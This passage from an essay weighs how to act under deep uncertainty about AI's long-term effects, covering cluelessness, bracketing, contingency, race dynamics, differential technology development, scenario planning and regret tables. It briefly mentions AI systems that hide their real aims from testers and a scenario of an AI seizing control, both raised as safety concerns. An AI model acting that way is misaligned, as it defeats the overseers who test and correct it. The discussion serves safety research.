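2. The evidence about those effects is so poor that a rational person's credences should cover a wide range.
3. Some probabilities in that range favour Make-A-Wish.
4. If maximality is correct, the person therefore need not prefer the nets.

Mogensen supports the second step with evidence about population. Saving children adds people directly, but parents who expect their children to survive tend to have fewer. Studies differ on which effect is larger. A bigger population might damage the environment or produce more inventions, and either could slightly change the risk of human extinction. He cites Bostrom's estimate that reducing that risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives, so even a tiny unknown effect could outweigh the lives that the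 nets save.

Kollin and colleagues illustrate the argument with invented numbers. The nets are worth 10 units to a child with malaria, and the wish is worth 1 unit to a sick child. People in the future lose 100 units if resources run out and gain 50 if they don't. The chance of running out is 30% if the donor pays for the wish, but anywhere from 30% to 80% if the donor pays for nets.

- The wish is worth 1 + 0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 50 = 6 units.
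- The nets are worth between 10 + 0.8 × (−100) + 0.2 × 50 = −60 and 10 + 0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 50 = 15 units.

Under maximality, the donor may choose either. Most people will find it far-fetched that one donation could affect the world's resources that much, but the argument requires only a tiny effect if the stakes are high enough.

Mogensen expects the same problem with efforts to reduce the risks of AI, because nobody has good evidence that these efforts achieve their long-term aims. He admits that he can't prove that credences should be so imprecise, and relies largely on intuition there. He is inclined to believe that the usual rankings of charities are correct, but claims that nobody has a convincing theory that supports them while taking the depth of our uncertainty seriously.

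Critics think the argument proves too much. In a forum discussion of the paper, *Andreas Mogensen's "Maximal Cluelessness"* (2019), Halstead wrote that similar reasoning would apply to his own interests, yet he would not walk blindly into the road. The reply is that we understand the mechanisms involved in crossing a road and have dealt with them many times. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* objects that reasonable judgment can be possible even when a question is very hard. This is a fair warning against treating cluelessness as permanent, but the donor still has to decide what to believe before anyone has done the research.

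### Possibilities nobody has thought of

The cases so far have involved only outcomes that somebody could describe. Engineers who introduced chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants around 1930 could not have sensibly estimated the probability that the chemicals would destroy the ozone layer, because nobody had thought of that possibility. DiGiovanni calls this problem "unawareness". The term also covers outcomes that people can describe only vaguely, such as "AI systems run the economy", which could be wonderful or terrible depending on the details.

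His argument concerns anyone who wants to do what is best for everyone, everywhere and at all times.

1. To prefer one act on these grounds, people need reason to expect that a far better-informed version of themselves would give it a higher expected value.
2. If they understand the possible consequences too coarsely, they have no basis for expecting this.
3. Because of unawareness, they do understand the consequences that coarsely, for any pair of acts.

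He concludes that such a person is not justified in preferring any act to any other on these grounds. Honesty, compassion and other moral reasons can still guide what people do.

Unawareness can widen the range of values an act might have. Suppose someone values an act's foreseen effects at +40 and assigns a 10% chance to outcomes that nobody has imagined. If the average value of those outcomes could be anything from −1,000 to +1,000, the act is worth between 0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −64 and 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 1,000 = +136. If the average were exactly zero, the act would be worth +36.

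Some critics think we should assume the net effect of unimagined outcomes is zero, since nobody knows which way they point. DiGiovanni replies that each newly discovered possibility is evidence about those still undiscovered, so the symmetry doesn't last. When a commenter, Robi Rahman, suggested updating in the direction the discoveries indicate, DiGiovanni answered that they indicate several directions at once. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, also argues that people may be more likely to think of possibilities they find interesting, which would make the known ones an unreliable sample.

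Lewis replies that forecasters do better than chance on hard political questions, so their guesses about which acts are better should be worth something too. DiGiovanni thinks this gives only weak support, because political forecasts concern familiar processes and forecasters learn within a few years whether they were right. DiGiovanni's premise about coarse understanding is plausible for the distant future, but much less plausible as a claim about every pair of acts, including a choice between helping a city and destroying it.

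The Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people trying to do the most good they can, held a competition for critiques of his argument in August 2026. It drew 76 essays (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*). In the winning essay, Elliott Thornley accepts imprecise credences but argues that they still justify some preferences.

To illustrate his point, suppose the city must choose between the AI tutors, worth 180p − 80, a rival scheme with exactly the opposite payoffs, worth 80 − 180p, and a pointless consultation, worth −1. Whatever p is, at least one of the two schemes is better than the consultation. But neither scheme is better than the consultation at every value of p from 0.3 to 0.6, so maximality permits the consultation. If the city can also toss a fair coin to choose between the two schemes, that option has an expected value of zero at every p. It is therefore always better than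 the consultation, so imprecise credences justify at least this preference.

The three judges, Mogensen, DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton, did not change their views significantly. Clifton replied that being best at some probability in the range is very weak support for an act that may look terrible at another. His reply is a good reason not to expect much guidance from Thornley's method, but it doesn't rescue the claim that no preference is ever justified.

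A commenter on DiGiovanni's *Cluelessness* asked why its argument should affect what people do, since we can't tell what to do if we are clueless and should do what we would have done anyway if we aren't. DiGiovanni answers that what people should do depends on which step of the argument is wrong. People who think best guesses are legitimate should try to weigh every consideration, however remote. Those who think they may ignore effects about which they are clueless should probably concentrate on the near future.

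### Setting aside effects about which one is clueless

Many people would choose the mosquito nets because they know what nets do for children and have no idea how nets will affect the year 3000. Kollin and colleagues develop this reasoning into a theory they call "bracketing" and give two versions of it.

Bottom-up bracketing considers people one at a time. It sets aside everyone for whom it is unclear which act is better, then adds up the effects on the rest. In the charity example, this means setting aside people in the future, and the nets come out ahead by 10 units to 1. But the method can also recommend an act that is certain to be worse overall. In the next table, E is an event whose probability could be anything from 0 to 1.

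| | Ann | Ben | Cara | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act A if E happens | 1 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| Act A if E does not happen | 1 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| Act B if E happens | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Act B if E does not happen | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

It is unclear which act is better for Ben or for Cara, so bottom-up bracketing counts only the effect on Ann and selects A. But B is worth 9 units more than A whatever happens.

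Top-down bracketing avoids this mistake by looking for the largest groups for which one act is clearly better (or exactly as good). Here the largest such group is all three people, so top-down bracketing recommends B. In the charity example, the group is the two children, so it still recommends the nets. Kollin and colleagues prefer this version. Impartial Partially (2026) defends the bottom-up version in *Bottom-Up Bracketing*, arguing that moral reasons come from individuals. On this view, only Ann has a clear complaint, and it is against B. But B's advantage also goes to individuals, and it is odd to ignore them merely because we don't know which of them will benefit.

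Both versions can produce circular preferences, in which A is better than B, B than C, and C than A, because each comparison may set aside different people. Kollin and colleagues deal with this by applying "wise choice" first, then using bracketing only to compare the plans that remain.

Bracketing generally favours near-term work, because people tend to be more clueless about the distant future. Comments on *Bracketing cluelessness*, a forum post about the theory, suggest that work on AI risk would then struggle to compete with the best animal welfare projects, but that unawareness can make nearer effects unclear too. DiGiovanni, who helped develop the theory, doubts that it will give much guidance in practice. Mosquito nets probably help some identifiable groups in the distant future and harm others, so a donor can't always set aside the distant future as a whole. The theory gives a principled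 form to a common intuition, but its results depend on how people group those affected.

### AI's direction and an act's direction

Not knowing whether AI will be good overall is different from not knowing whether a particular act is good. To judge AI's net effect, we compare the world with AI to the world without it, whereas to judge an act, we compare what happens if someone performs it with what happens if they don't. Greaves notes that comparing two acts doesn't require estimating the total value of either.

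Suppose AI will turn out to be worth either +1,000 or −1,000 units. A hospital already uses an AI system that sometimes recommends the wrong dose, and an engineer can repair it. The repair would prevent 5 units of harm to patients.

| | AI is good overall | AI is bad overall |
|---|---|---|
| Without the repair | +1,000 | −1,000 |
| With the repair | +1,005 | −995 |
| Effect of the repair | +5 | +5 |

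The engineer has no need to know AI's overall direction, because the repair is worth the same in both cases.

The value of some acts depends on whether AI is good overall. Suppose that bringing AI's effects forward by a year is worth +10 if AI is good overall and −10 if it is bad. If the credence that AI is good ranges from 0.3 to 0.6, a law that speeds AI up by a year has an expected value between −4 and +2, so uncertainty about AI makes it unclear whether the law's expected value is positive or negative.

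The direction of an act's effect can be unknown even when everyone agrees which outcome would be better. A campaign for safer AI might aim to make the +1,000 outcome more likely, and each percentage point of added probability would be worth 0.01 × 2,000 = 20 units. But the campaign might frighten careful companies out of the field and leave the careless ones. If it could change the chance of a good outcome by anything from −0.5 to +1 percentage points, it is worth between −10 and +20 units. Kollin and colleagues, citing the philosopher Simon Friederich, make the same point about lock-in. We may know that human extinction would be bad without knowing which acts make it less likely. Cutting nuclear arsenals could weaken deterrence, and research meant to prevent pandemics could help someone make a biological weapon.

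DiGiovanni would say that the repair has unknown side effects too. For example, it might make hospitals trust AI more and so speed up its adoption. This is possible, but uncertainty about AI as a whole doesn't establish that the repair would have this effect. The size of the side effect also matters. Even if the repair brought AI's effects forward by a year, it would be worth between 5 − 4 = +1 and 5 + 2 = +7, so it would still be good at every probability in the range.

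If the stakes were higher, a much smaller side effect could make it unclear whether the repair was good or bad overall. If a year's advance were worth plus or minus 10,000 units, a repair that brought AI forward by one day would be worth from about −6 to +10. An engineer with a precise credence of 50% would still value it at +5, because the possible gain and loss from that day would cancel out.

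## Whether large stakes of unknown direction give a reason to act

The size of the change from AI doesn't by itself establish that people should work on how it goes. The common argument that they should, because AI will matter enormously, needs three further premises.

1. The direction of the change is not yet fixed.
2. Some act available to the person can shift it.
3. The person can tell which way the act will shift it.

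Suppose the future with AI will be worth either +100 or −100 units, with equal chance. An act that raises the chance of the good future from 50% to 51% is worth 0.51 × 100 − 0.49 × 100 = 2 units. An act that is equally likely to raise or lower that chance by one point is worth ½ × 2 − ½ × 2 = 0. The table gives the value of an act that moves the chance up or down by one point.

| Chance that the act pushes the right way | Stakes of ±100 | Stakes of ±10,000 |
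|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.4 | −40 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | +0.4 | +40 |
| 100% | +2 | +200 |

Larger stakes multiply an act's expected value before its cost is subtracted, so they cannot turn zero into a gain, and they make a misguided act more harmful. They do lower the chance of pushing the right way that is needed to justify the cost. If an act costs 50 units and could gain or lose 100, it is worth doing only if the chance of pushing the right way is above 75%. If it could gain or lose 10,000, anything above 50.25% is enough. But the chance must always exceed 50%, and people in a state of complex cluelessness cannot say whether theirs does.

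The argument requires much less confidence in the premise that the direction is still open. Someone who is 90% sure the direction is already fixed should still value a reliable one-point improvement at a tenth of its full worth, which is 0.2 units at the lower stakes and 20 at the higher. A sceptic who rejects the argument on this ground alone has to be almost certain that nobody can change the outcome.

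### Whether the direction is still open

Whether AI's direction is still open is a question of contingency, meaning how much that direction depends on a few specific actions. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill's example of low contingency is the extinction of the glyptodonts, giant relatives of the armadillo that died out about 12,000 years ago, probably in part because humans hunted them. Their absence is extremely persistent, but a hunter who spared one would have made little difference, because another hunter would probably have killed it.

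In *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022) ask how much of the value of a state of affairs we can attribute to one agent's decision at one time. A simple measure of this contingency is the share of its duration for which the state of affairs would otherwise have been absent. For example, a law that lasts 200 years but would otherwise have come 50 years later has a contingency of 25%. Contingency depends on which agent we consider. AI's direction could depend heavily on what the American and Chinese governments agree but hardly at all on what any one engineer does.

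Technological determinists believe that technology shapes society much more than society shapes technology. In *Do Machines Make History?*, Heilbroner (1967) defended a moderate version, arguing that productive technologies arrive in a roughly fixed order because each needs the knowledge and skills that earlier ones supplied. Hero of Alexandria built a steam-powered toy in antiquity, but James Watt and Matthew Boulton still struggled in the eighteenth century to make a piston fit its cylinder. Heilbroner also thought that a technology requires work to be organised in a certain way. Craftsmen with hand tools could work at home and choose their hours, but workers in a steam-powered factory had to be there while the engine was running.

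Heilbroner was much less sure about politics. The Soviet Union had the same kind of factories as capitalist countries but called itself socialist. He thought computers would certainly bring technicians and bureaucrats, but he could not say whether they would bring "the latter-day capitalist or the commissar". His determinism is therefore a much better guide to how work will change than to whether the change will be good. He also believed technology had the most power over society when markets had released technical change and governments had few means of guiding it, so stronger public control could reduce that power.

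Social constructivists, a school of historians and sociologists, reply that the technologies themselves could have been different. Their studies of how people designed the bicycle and the aeroplane found competing visions and many dead ends. Heilbroner accepted part of this, noting that interchangeable parts appeared first in France and then in England, where neither government nor buyers showed enough interest, but succeeded in America, where the government supported them and labour was expensive.

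In a 2025 interview with the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, Allan Dafoe, who studied this debate before joining Google DeepMind, described how he tried to reconcile the two sides. Researchers who study individual decisions usually conclude that people had choices, while those who study centuries usually find trends that nobody chose. Dafoe thinks both can be right. Wind and thrown stones explain the ripples on water, but someone who studies only ripples will miss the Moon's effect on the tides.

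Dafoe attributes the long trends to military and economic competition, which forces groups to adopt a useful technology or lose resources to those that do. His main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for about 250 years. They gathered gunsmiths in one place and, in his account, paid them not to make guns until the skill was lost. Historians dispute how completely Japan gave up firearms. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon to demand trade. Within about fifteen years, Japan had undergone a revolution and set out to learn all it could about Western industry.

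Japan could refuse modern weapons only until a stronger power intervened, and it probably held out that long only because it was an island. But even after Perry arrived with his cannon, Japan could still choose what kind of schools and constitution to have. Competition may similarly leave countries little choice about whether to use AI, but much more choice about how to regulate and design it. The direction of the change may depend on those choices, so it can remain undecided even if adoption is nearly inevitable.

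Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, considers whether competition might settle those matters too. He defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is farming, which spread because farmers outnumbered foragers and tended to win fights over territory. Jared Diamond called agriculture a mistake, but Assadi points out that nobody chose it. In one of his speculative examples, digital minds compete for work and gradually lose any traits that don't help them do it, possibly including consciousness.

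Assadi finds it difficult to see how humanity could avoid such a future without at least one of three things:

- a world government that can ban practices people don't want
- agreements strong enough to stop rivals from gaining an advantage through such practices
- defences so strong that a community can ignore its rivals

Someone might give the first a 20% chance, the second 30% if there is no world government, and the third 20% if there is neither. The chance of having none of them is then 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 45%. If an evolutionary future is inevitable without them, this person must give it a probability of at least 45%. To get below 5%, they would have to give each of the three a chance of about 64%.

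History also contains evidence that societies can choose their course despite competition. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although Assadi thinks this harms their economies. Some constitutions have lasted for centuries. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, stopped overfishing without any outside authority by limiting licences, drawing lots for numbered fishing spots and moving along one spot each day. Assadi replies that competition may be unusually weak now, because people have far more wealth than they need to survive and technology changes too fast for the most competitive practices to take over.

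A future that nobody chose could still be good, and it could still depend on earlier events. In the urn model of path dependence, nobody chooses the final share of red balls, but one early draw can change it greatly. The possibility of an evolutionary future is therefore a stronger reason to doubt that people can aim at a particular outcome than to doubt that their acts will make a difference.

### Cowen and Alexander on radical uncertainty

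In March 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen published *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, which The Free Press reprinted as *There Is No Turning Back on AI*. He argues roughly as follows.

1. Nobody at the start of printing or of the fossil fuel era foresaw its long-term effects.
2. AI is a similarly radical change, so nobody can foresee its long-term effects either, and every specific scenario, including human extinction, is unlikely.
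3. The long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway, so stopping AI would not preserve it.
4. AI offers immense benefits, and if America waits, China may take the lead.
5. America should therefore go ahead.

Scott Alexander replied on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to reason that because nobody knows what will happen, everything will be fine. His own argument has three steps.

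1. If nobody can predict AI's effects, nobody can predict that they will be safe.
2. Anyone who thinks extinction is very unlikely therefore needs evidence for that, beyond the uncertainty itself.
3. Cowen gives none, so his uncertainty does not support going ahead.

Alexander considers whether the record of past inventions could provide such evidence. Perhaps a hundred major ones have appeared since agriculture and none has killed everyone, which suggests a risk near 0%. But he says that about a dozen human ancestors each gave rise to a more intelligent species that wiped them out, which suggests a risk near 100%. Somebody therefore has to argue for one comparison over the other. He also considers the number of possible outcomes. Astronomers who saw a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth could list a hundred things it might do, but that would not make the chance of an attack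 1%.

Alexander is right that uncertainty is not evidence of safety. But his own rule for total uncertainty, giving a statement a probability of 50%, is no better than the reasoning he criticises. Someone with no idea what AI will do would have to give 50% each to extinction, lasting prosperity and little change, which adds up to 150%. His estimate of a 33% chance of extinction therefore has to rest on particular arguments about AI, as he accepts.

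He also barely addresses Cowen's comparison with the alternative. A passenger who doubts that a plane is safe can stay at home, but Cowen denies that we have that option with AI. Cowen is right that we should compare AI with what would happen without it, which may also be dangerous. But besides stopping or going ahead at full speed, people could go ahead more slowly or with more safeguards.

Cowen is also selective in his uncertainty. He says that nobody can foresee a radical technology's longer-term effects, but he expects AI's benefits to outweigh its harms considerably. Justin Weinberg points out in Daily Nous' *Thinking about Life with AI* that even predicting that AI will cause great upheaval is bold. And some dangers are easier to foresee than a technology's effects over a century. A commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen’s Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn* gives the example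 of engineers who can tell that a certain nuclear reactor design might melt down, even if they know nothing about nuclear power's long-term effects.

Cowen and Alexander disagree less about what to do than their rhetoric suggests, because Cowen supports work on making AI systems do what people intend and has funded some of it. An example could value a good future at +100 and extinction at −1,000, then compare Alexander's 33% chance of extinction with a 1% chance, one possible reading of Cowen's "distant possibility".

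| Chance of extinction | Expected value of going ahead | Value of lowering the chance by one point |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 67 − 330 = −263 | +11 |
| 1% | 99 − 10 = +89 | +11 |

If not having AI is worth zero, the choice between stopping and going ahead depends on whose estimate of the risk is right, but the value of reducing that risk by one percentage point does not. People who disagree completely about how AI will turn out can therefore agree to fund the same safety work, provided they also agree on roughly how much it will reduce the risk.

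Slowing AI down is harder to agree on, because people disagree about which way that would shift the outcome. In *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), Cowen objects that people who fear AI are too willing to reduce freedom and strengthen the state to prevent an uncertain harm. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thinks some form of superintelligence will very probably arrive within twenty years, and sees AI's use in bioweapons research as a real threat. But according to *Dean Ball on how AI is a huge deal* (Wiblin, 2025), he opposes for now the regulation that many people think such a large change justifies, partly because he thinks democratic governments are meant to react to events.

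### Races caused by the belief itself

People who say that AI will transform society may influence how it does so. Fisher and Severini argue that companies and states that regard artificial general intelligence as inevitable feel immense pressure to build it first. They think that if it does become inevitable, this will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. Dotson (2015) connects the similar belief that some technologies are unavoidable with "permissionless innovation", the idea that companies should be free to try new technologies without prior approval. Voters who think they cannot stop a technology have less reason to demand a say in it.

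To see when such a belief makes a bad outcome more likely, imagine a company that could skip a safety test. Skipping it would raise the company's chance of finishing first by ten percentage points and the chance of a disaster by one point.

| What the company's managers believe | Gain from speed | Loss from added risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning is worth 10, and a disaster would cost them 200 | 1 | 2 | Run the test |
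| Both figures are ten times as large | 10 | 20 | Run the test |
| Only the prize is ten times as large | 10 | 2 | Skip the test |
| The original figures, but other people would bear 90% of the disaster | 1 | 0.2 | Skip the test |

Believing that AI will be a bigger change doesn't make these managers less careful if they apply the belief equally to the prize and the disaster and would bear all the harm themselves, but it does if they think mainly of the prize. When other people would bear most of the harm, the belief can increase the managers' gain from skipping the test even if they apply it equally. In the last row they gain 0.8 units by skipping the test, so a fine of 5 units would deter them. If they come to believe that both the prize and the disaster are ten times as large, they gain 8 units and will skip the test and pay the fine.

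Fear of a rival has a similar effect. If the managers in the first row also think they would lose 50 units if a rival won, hurrying is worth another 0.10 × 50 = 5 units to them, and they will skip the test, believing this is safer. Cowen's worry about a Chinese lead could encourage this reasoning, although he also wants developers to work on safety.

People who warn about transformative AI can answer that governments also listen to them. In May 2023 many leading AI researchers signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Fisher and Severini report that less than two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, cited such warnings when he proposed steps towards international governance of AI. Some people who expect the greatest change also want AI development to slow down. In a July 2026 interview presented by Rodriguez and Cox, the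 guest proposed that the United States and China agree to slow it, though even on his slower path only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s.

Dafoe adds that people who want to influence history need to know what they can change. Telling them that competition doesn't matter might make them feel more powerful but lead them to waste their efforts. Keeping quiet about AI's importance would also do little once rival companies and governments are convinced of it.

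Fisher and Severini want people to appreciate how hard it is to be confident that AI will be transformative, because doubt gives governments and companies room to make choices. That is a good reason not to call transformation inevitable, but it does little to justify understating its probability. Nobody has measured whether predictions of transformative AI have done more to speed up the race to build it or to strengthen controls on it. People who make these predictions can at least describe the possible losses as fully as the possible gains, and say who would bear the losses.

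### Differential technology development

People who cannot stop a technology may still be able to change what arrives before it. Differential technology development is the attempt to speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Dafoe's example is the seatbelt, which someone could have invented before the car. Other methods are to develop a defence in advance, such as a vaccine against a disease that might spread, or to make a safer substitute cheaper, such as solar power in place of fossil fuels.

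Suppose a dangerous AI capability will arrive in year 10 and a safeguard against it in year 15, and each year between them carries a 2% risk of catastrophe. The total risk is 1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%. If researchers bring the safeguard forward to year 12, the risk falls to 1 − 0.98² ≈ 4.0%, even though both technologies still arrive. The method can therefore work even if Heilbroner is right that much of the sequence of technologies is fixed, as long as developing the safeguard doesn't require having the dangerous capability first.

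Dafoe considers the idea very important but doubts that people can often apply it. They first have to find two technically possible paths, which is hard enough that anyone who could reliably identify even the next workable step in a technology could make a fortune. They then have to predict where each path leads, including the later inventions it makes possible.

Researchers concerned about safety developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training AI systems on people's judgments of their answers. The method also helped make chatbots useful enough to sell, which makes its net effect hard to judge. Dafoe suggests that without those researchers, companies might have solved the same problem perhaps two years later, because customers don't want an assistant that ignores their instructions. Critics go further and say the method may have made things worse by speeding up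 AI.

Both possibilities change the numbers in the example. If companies would have produced the safeguard by year 13 anyway, the researchers advanced it by only one year and cut the risk from 5.9% to 4.0%. If their work also brought the dangerous capability forward from year 10 to year 6, society would face it for six years without the safeguard instead of five. The risk would rise from 9.6% to 11.4%, so the researchers would have done harm even though their technology worked as intended.

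Dafoe still thinks safety research is a very good bet overall. He recommends concentrating on problems that companies will not solve in time on their own. One is how to detect an AI system that hides its real aims from the people testing it. Companies may have little reason to solve this problem for today's products, and it might become serious only when AI systems are already very powerful.

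## Testing plans against many possible futures

People who disagree about what AI will bring can still compare plans for it. They can list several possible futures, work out how each plan would do in each, and look for a plan that does reasonably well in all of them. The oil company Shell did this in the 1970s with a handful of written scenarios. Researchers have since used computers to test plans in hundreds or thousands of futures.

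### Scenario planning at Shell

In the late 1960s, Shell planned six years ahead on the assumption that the oil business would keep growing much as before. Pierre Wack, the economist who directed the study of Shell's business environment from 1971 to 1981, thought forecasts were dangerous because they were often right. Wack (1985) argues in *Scenarios* that companies come to trust forecasts, and that the forecasts then fail at the major turning points, when companies need them most.

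Wack's first attempt, for Shell's French company, combined two uncertainties: whether natural gas would be plentiful, and whether France would open up its oil market. The four resulting scenarios were little help to managers, because they led only to obvious, conflicting strategies. He concluded that planners also had to work out what was already settled. If heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, for example, the water will reach Rishikesh within two days and Allahabad a few days later.

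Wack's team therefore began with the driving forces, which for Shell were mainly the interests of the countries that sold and bought oil. Iran's reserves would start to shrink within about five years, so it would soon gain more from higher prices than from higher output. Saudi Arabia would earn more than it could usefully spend. No exporter had both large reserves and a good use for more money, yet demand for imported oil was growing fast. The planners concluded that the price would rise sharply, and that only the date and size of the rise were uncertain.

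Shell's planners then wrote a few internally consistent futures. One family of scenarios, from 1972, had a disruption in oil supply around 1975, followed by different responses from governments and companies. Another family assumed that supply would somehow be sufficient, and the planners included it partly to show managers how much they were taking for granted. One scenario in this second family required three very unlikely conditions: companies had to find huge reserves in every oil region, exporters had to be happy to use up their oil, and no war or accident could ever interrupt supply. Shell's staff gave the necessary discoveries a 30% chance in any one region. If there had been four regions with independent chances, the probability of success in all of them would have been 0.3⁴ ≈ 0.8%.

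Finally, Shell asked its main operating companies to test their strategies in several of these futures. In 1973 the planners added two "phantom" scenarios, in which the disruption came five or fifteen years late. They believed in neither, but used them to measure the company's regret if it prepared for a crisis that didn't arrive. Regret is the gap between what a plan yields in a given future and what the best plan for that future would have yielded.

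### Whether scenarios improve decisions

When the oil crisis came in the autumn of 1973, Shell's managers had at least thought about the possibility. In 1981, when other companies were stockpiling oil after the outbreak of the Iran–Iraq war, Shell sold its excess before prices collapsed. But Wack also reports that after the 1972 presentations, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on the scenarios, while the rest found them interesting and carried on as before.

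This is weak evidence that the method works. It comes from one company and largely from the man who ran the exercise, and companies that prepared for the wrong futures have little reason to publish their experience. The method should be judged by whether people who use scenarios make better decisions than similar people who don't, not by how many predictions come true, since prediction was never really the purpose of Shell's scenarios (Harvard Business Review, 2013).

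Shardul Phadnis and colleagues (2015) came closer to such a test in field experiments with experts judging long-range transport investments. The experts favoured an investment more after reading a scenario in which it did well, and less after reading one in which it did badly. Those who changed their minds tended to move towards more flexible investments. Scenarios can therefore change decisions, but the experiments could not show whether the new decisions were better.

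A vivid scenario could therefore have too much influence. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in the next year. They asked another group how likely it was that, in the same period, the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would then break off relations. Added detail can't make a forecast more probable, but the second group's estimate was about three times as high.

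People are also drawn to stories about a single dramatic event. A scenario in which an AI system seizes control on a particular day is easier to remember than one in which workers lose bargaining power over forty years, regardless of which is more likely. Planners can reduce this bias by describing slow changes in as much detail as sudden ones. They should also remind readers that the share of scenarios that end badly is not the probability of a bad outcome.

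### Robust decision making

Any small set of scenarios leaves out most of what could happen. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) presents a method for dealing with this, which its authors developed at RAND, an American research organisation. It is meant for deep uncertainty, in which people don't know, or can't agree on, how the world works, how likely the possibilities are, or how to value the results. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, says the method aims to improve decisions rather than predictions.

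1. List the options, the uncertainties that nobody involved controls, the models that connect actions to results, and the measures for judging those results.
2. Use a computer to run many combinations of options and uncertainties.
3. Calculate each plan's regret in each future, and pick out a plan whose regret is small in most of them.
4. Search for futures in which that plan fails.
5. Revise the plan and test it again.
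6. When further revision no longer helps, ask how likely the remaining failures would have to be before another plan became the better choice.

Lempert and his co-authors demonstrated this by asking how the world could grow richer over the twenty-first century without ruining its environment. They judged plans by four measures, which differed in whether they counted only rich countries or the whole world and whether they weighted the environment separately.

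The team first tried a modest policy to make pollution per unit of output fall one percentage point a year faster. It did well on all four measures in three scenarios modelled on those of a well-known group of environmental scholars. When they varied the assumptions more widely by computer, the policy failed badly wherever the economy grew much faster than technology became cleaner. A crash programme did well in those futures but wasted money in others. All sixteen fixed policies the team tried had large regrets somewhere, so testing only the three scenarios would have been seriously misleading.

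The team then tried policies that adjust as events unfold. One set a ten-year pollution target that had to be met whatever the cost, which wrecked the economies of poor countries in futures where cleaner technology was very expensive. The next version, Safety Valve, relaxed the target if the cost went above 1% of national income. It had high regret in only 51 of 2,278 futures. In the worst of these, pollution grew unchecked and led to waves of epidemics.

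A stricter policy did better in those 51 futures. Lempert and colleagues calculated that it would be the better choice overall only if each of the 51 was nearly ten times as likely as each of the other 2,227, which would give the 51 a combined probability of about 19% (510 ÷ (510 + 2,227)). When the team allowed for a surprise breakthrough in technology, Safety Valve failed in 61 of 2,264 futures. Each of those 61 then had to be only about five times as likely as each of the others, for a combined probability of roughly 12%.

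This reduces an argument about thousands of futures to a question about one probability, which people can often answer without a precise estimate. Someone who puts the chance of such a failure anywhere between 1% and 10% can choose Safety Valve. However, the answer is only as reliable as the model, and this one was simple. It could not represent better public health, for instance, which might have prevented the epidemics. Lempert and colleagues offered it as a demonstration and made no policy recommendations.

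### Lima's water supply

In *Robust Decision-Making in the Water Sector*, Kalra, Groves and colleagues (2015) applied the method to water planning in Lima, Peru, a city of nearly ten million people that gets about 6 mm of rain a year. The city's water utility planned twelve large projects costing $2.3 billion and was considering two more for another $400 million. The researchers worked with the utility's staff to test these projects in 300 futures for 2040, which combined different levels of demand with different changes in river flow. They counted a set of projects as successful if it met at least 90% of monthly demand 90% of the time.

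Without new projects, the city would run short of water if demand rose above about 920 million cubic metres a year. Demand was already 855 million, and the utility expected it to reach 1,125 million by 2040. The best set of projects within the full budget cost $2.48 billion. A set of ten projects costing $1.83 billion did just as well across the 300 futures. The main difference was that the cheaper set left out a reservoir and a desalination plant for the north of the city, where other projects would already meet demand.

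In many futures no set of projects was enough, because demand grew too much or the rivers shrank. The utility would then also have to reduce leaks and persuade people to use less water. The results gave the utility a strong reason to consider such measures, although the researchers had not set out to compare them with new construction.

These savings are measured against the utility's original plan, and an ordinary cost comparison might have found some of them, since the north clearly had more projects than it needed. The finding that even the full plan could fail depended more on testing a wide range of futures. Nobody can check the results against actual conditions in Lima until 2040. Several of the researchers also worked for the company that had supplied the software for Lempert's original study. The World Bank's *Preparing for Future Droughts in Lima, Peru* (2019) later applied similar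 methods to the utility's drought plan.

Water planners have models of rivers and long records of rainfall. No one has a comparable model of how AI will change society, so anyone applying these methods to AI has to estimate many of the numbers using their own judgment.

### A regret table for AI

Suppose a government is choosing whether to speed AI up, slow it down across the board, or build the capacity to monitor AI's effects and correct problems. The table gives each plan's value in three futures, in invented units, with its regret in brackets.

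| Plan | Good future | Mixed future | Bad future | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up | 100 (0) | 20 (5) | −100 (70) | 70 |
| Slow down | 40 (60) | 20 (5) | −40 (10) | 60 |
| Monitor and correct | 80 (20) | 25 (0) | −30 (0) | 20 |

In the bad future, for example, the best available result is −30, so speeding up has a regret of −30 − (−100) = 70. The minimax regret rule, which the statistician Leonard Savage discussed in the 1950s, selects the plan whose largest regret is smallest, which here is monitoring.

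Slowing down yields less than monitoring in every future in the table, so anyone who accepts these numbers should reject it without needing any special rule, whatever they expect to happen. The choice between speeding up and monitoring depends on how likely each future is. Speeding up yields 20 more than monitoring in the good future and 70 less in the bad one. If the bad future has more than about a 22% chance, monitoring has the higher expected value however the remaining probability is split between the other two.

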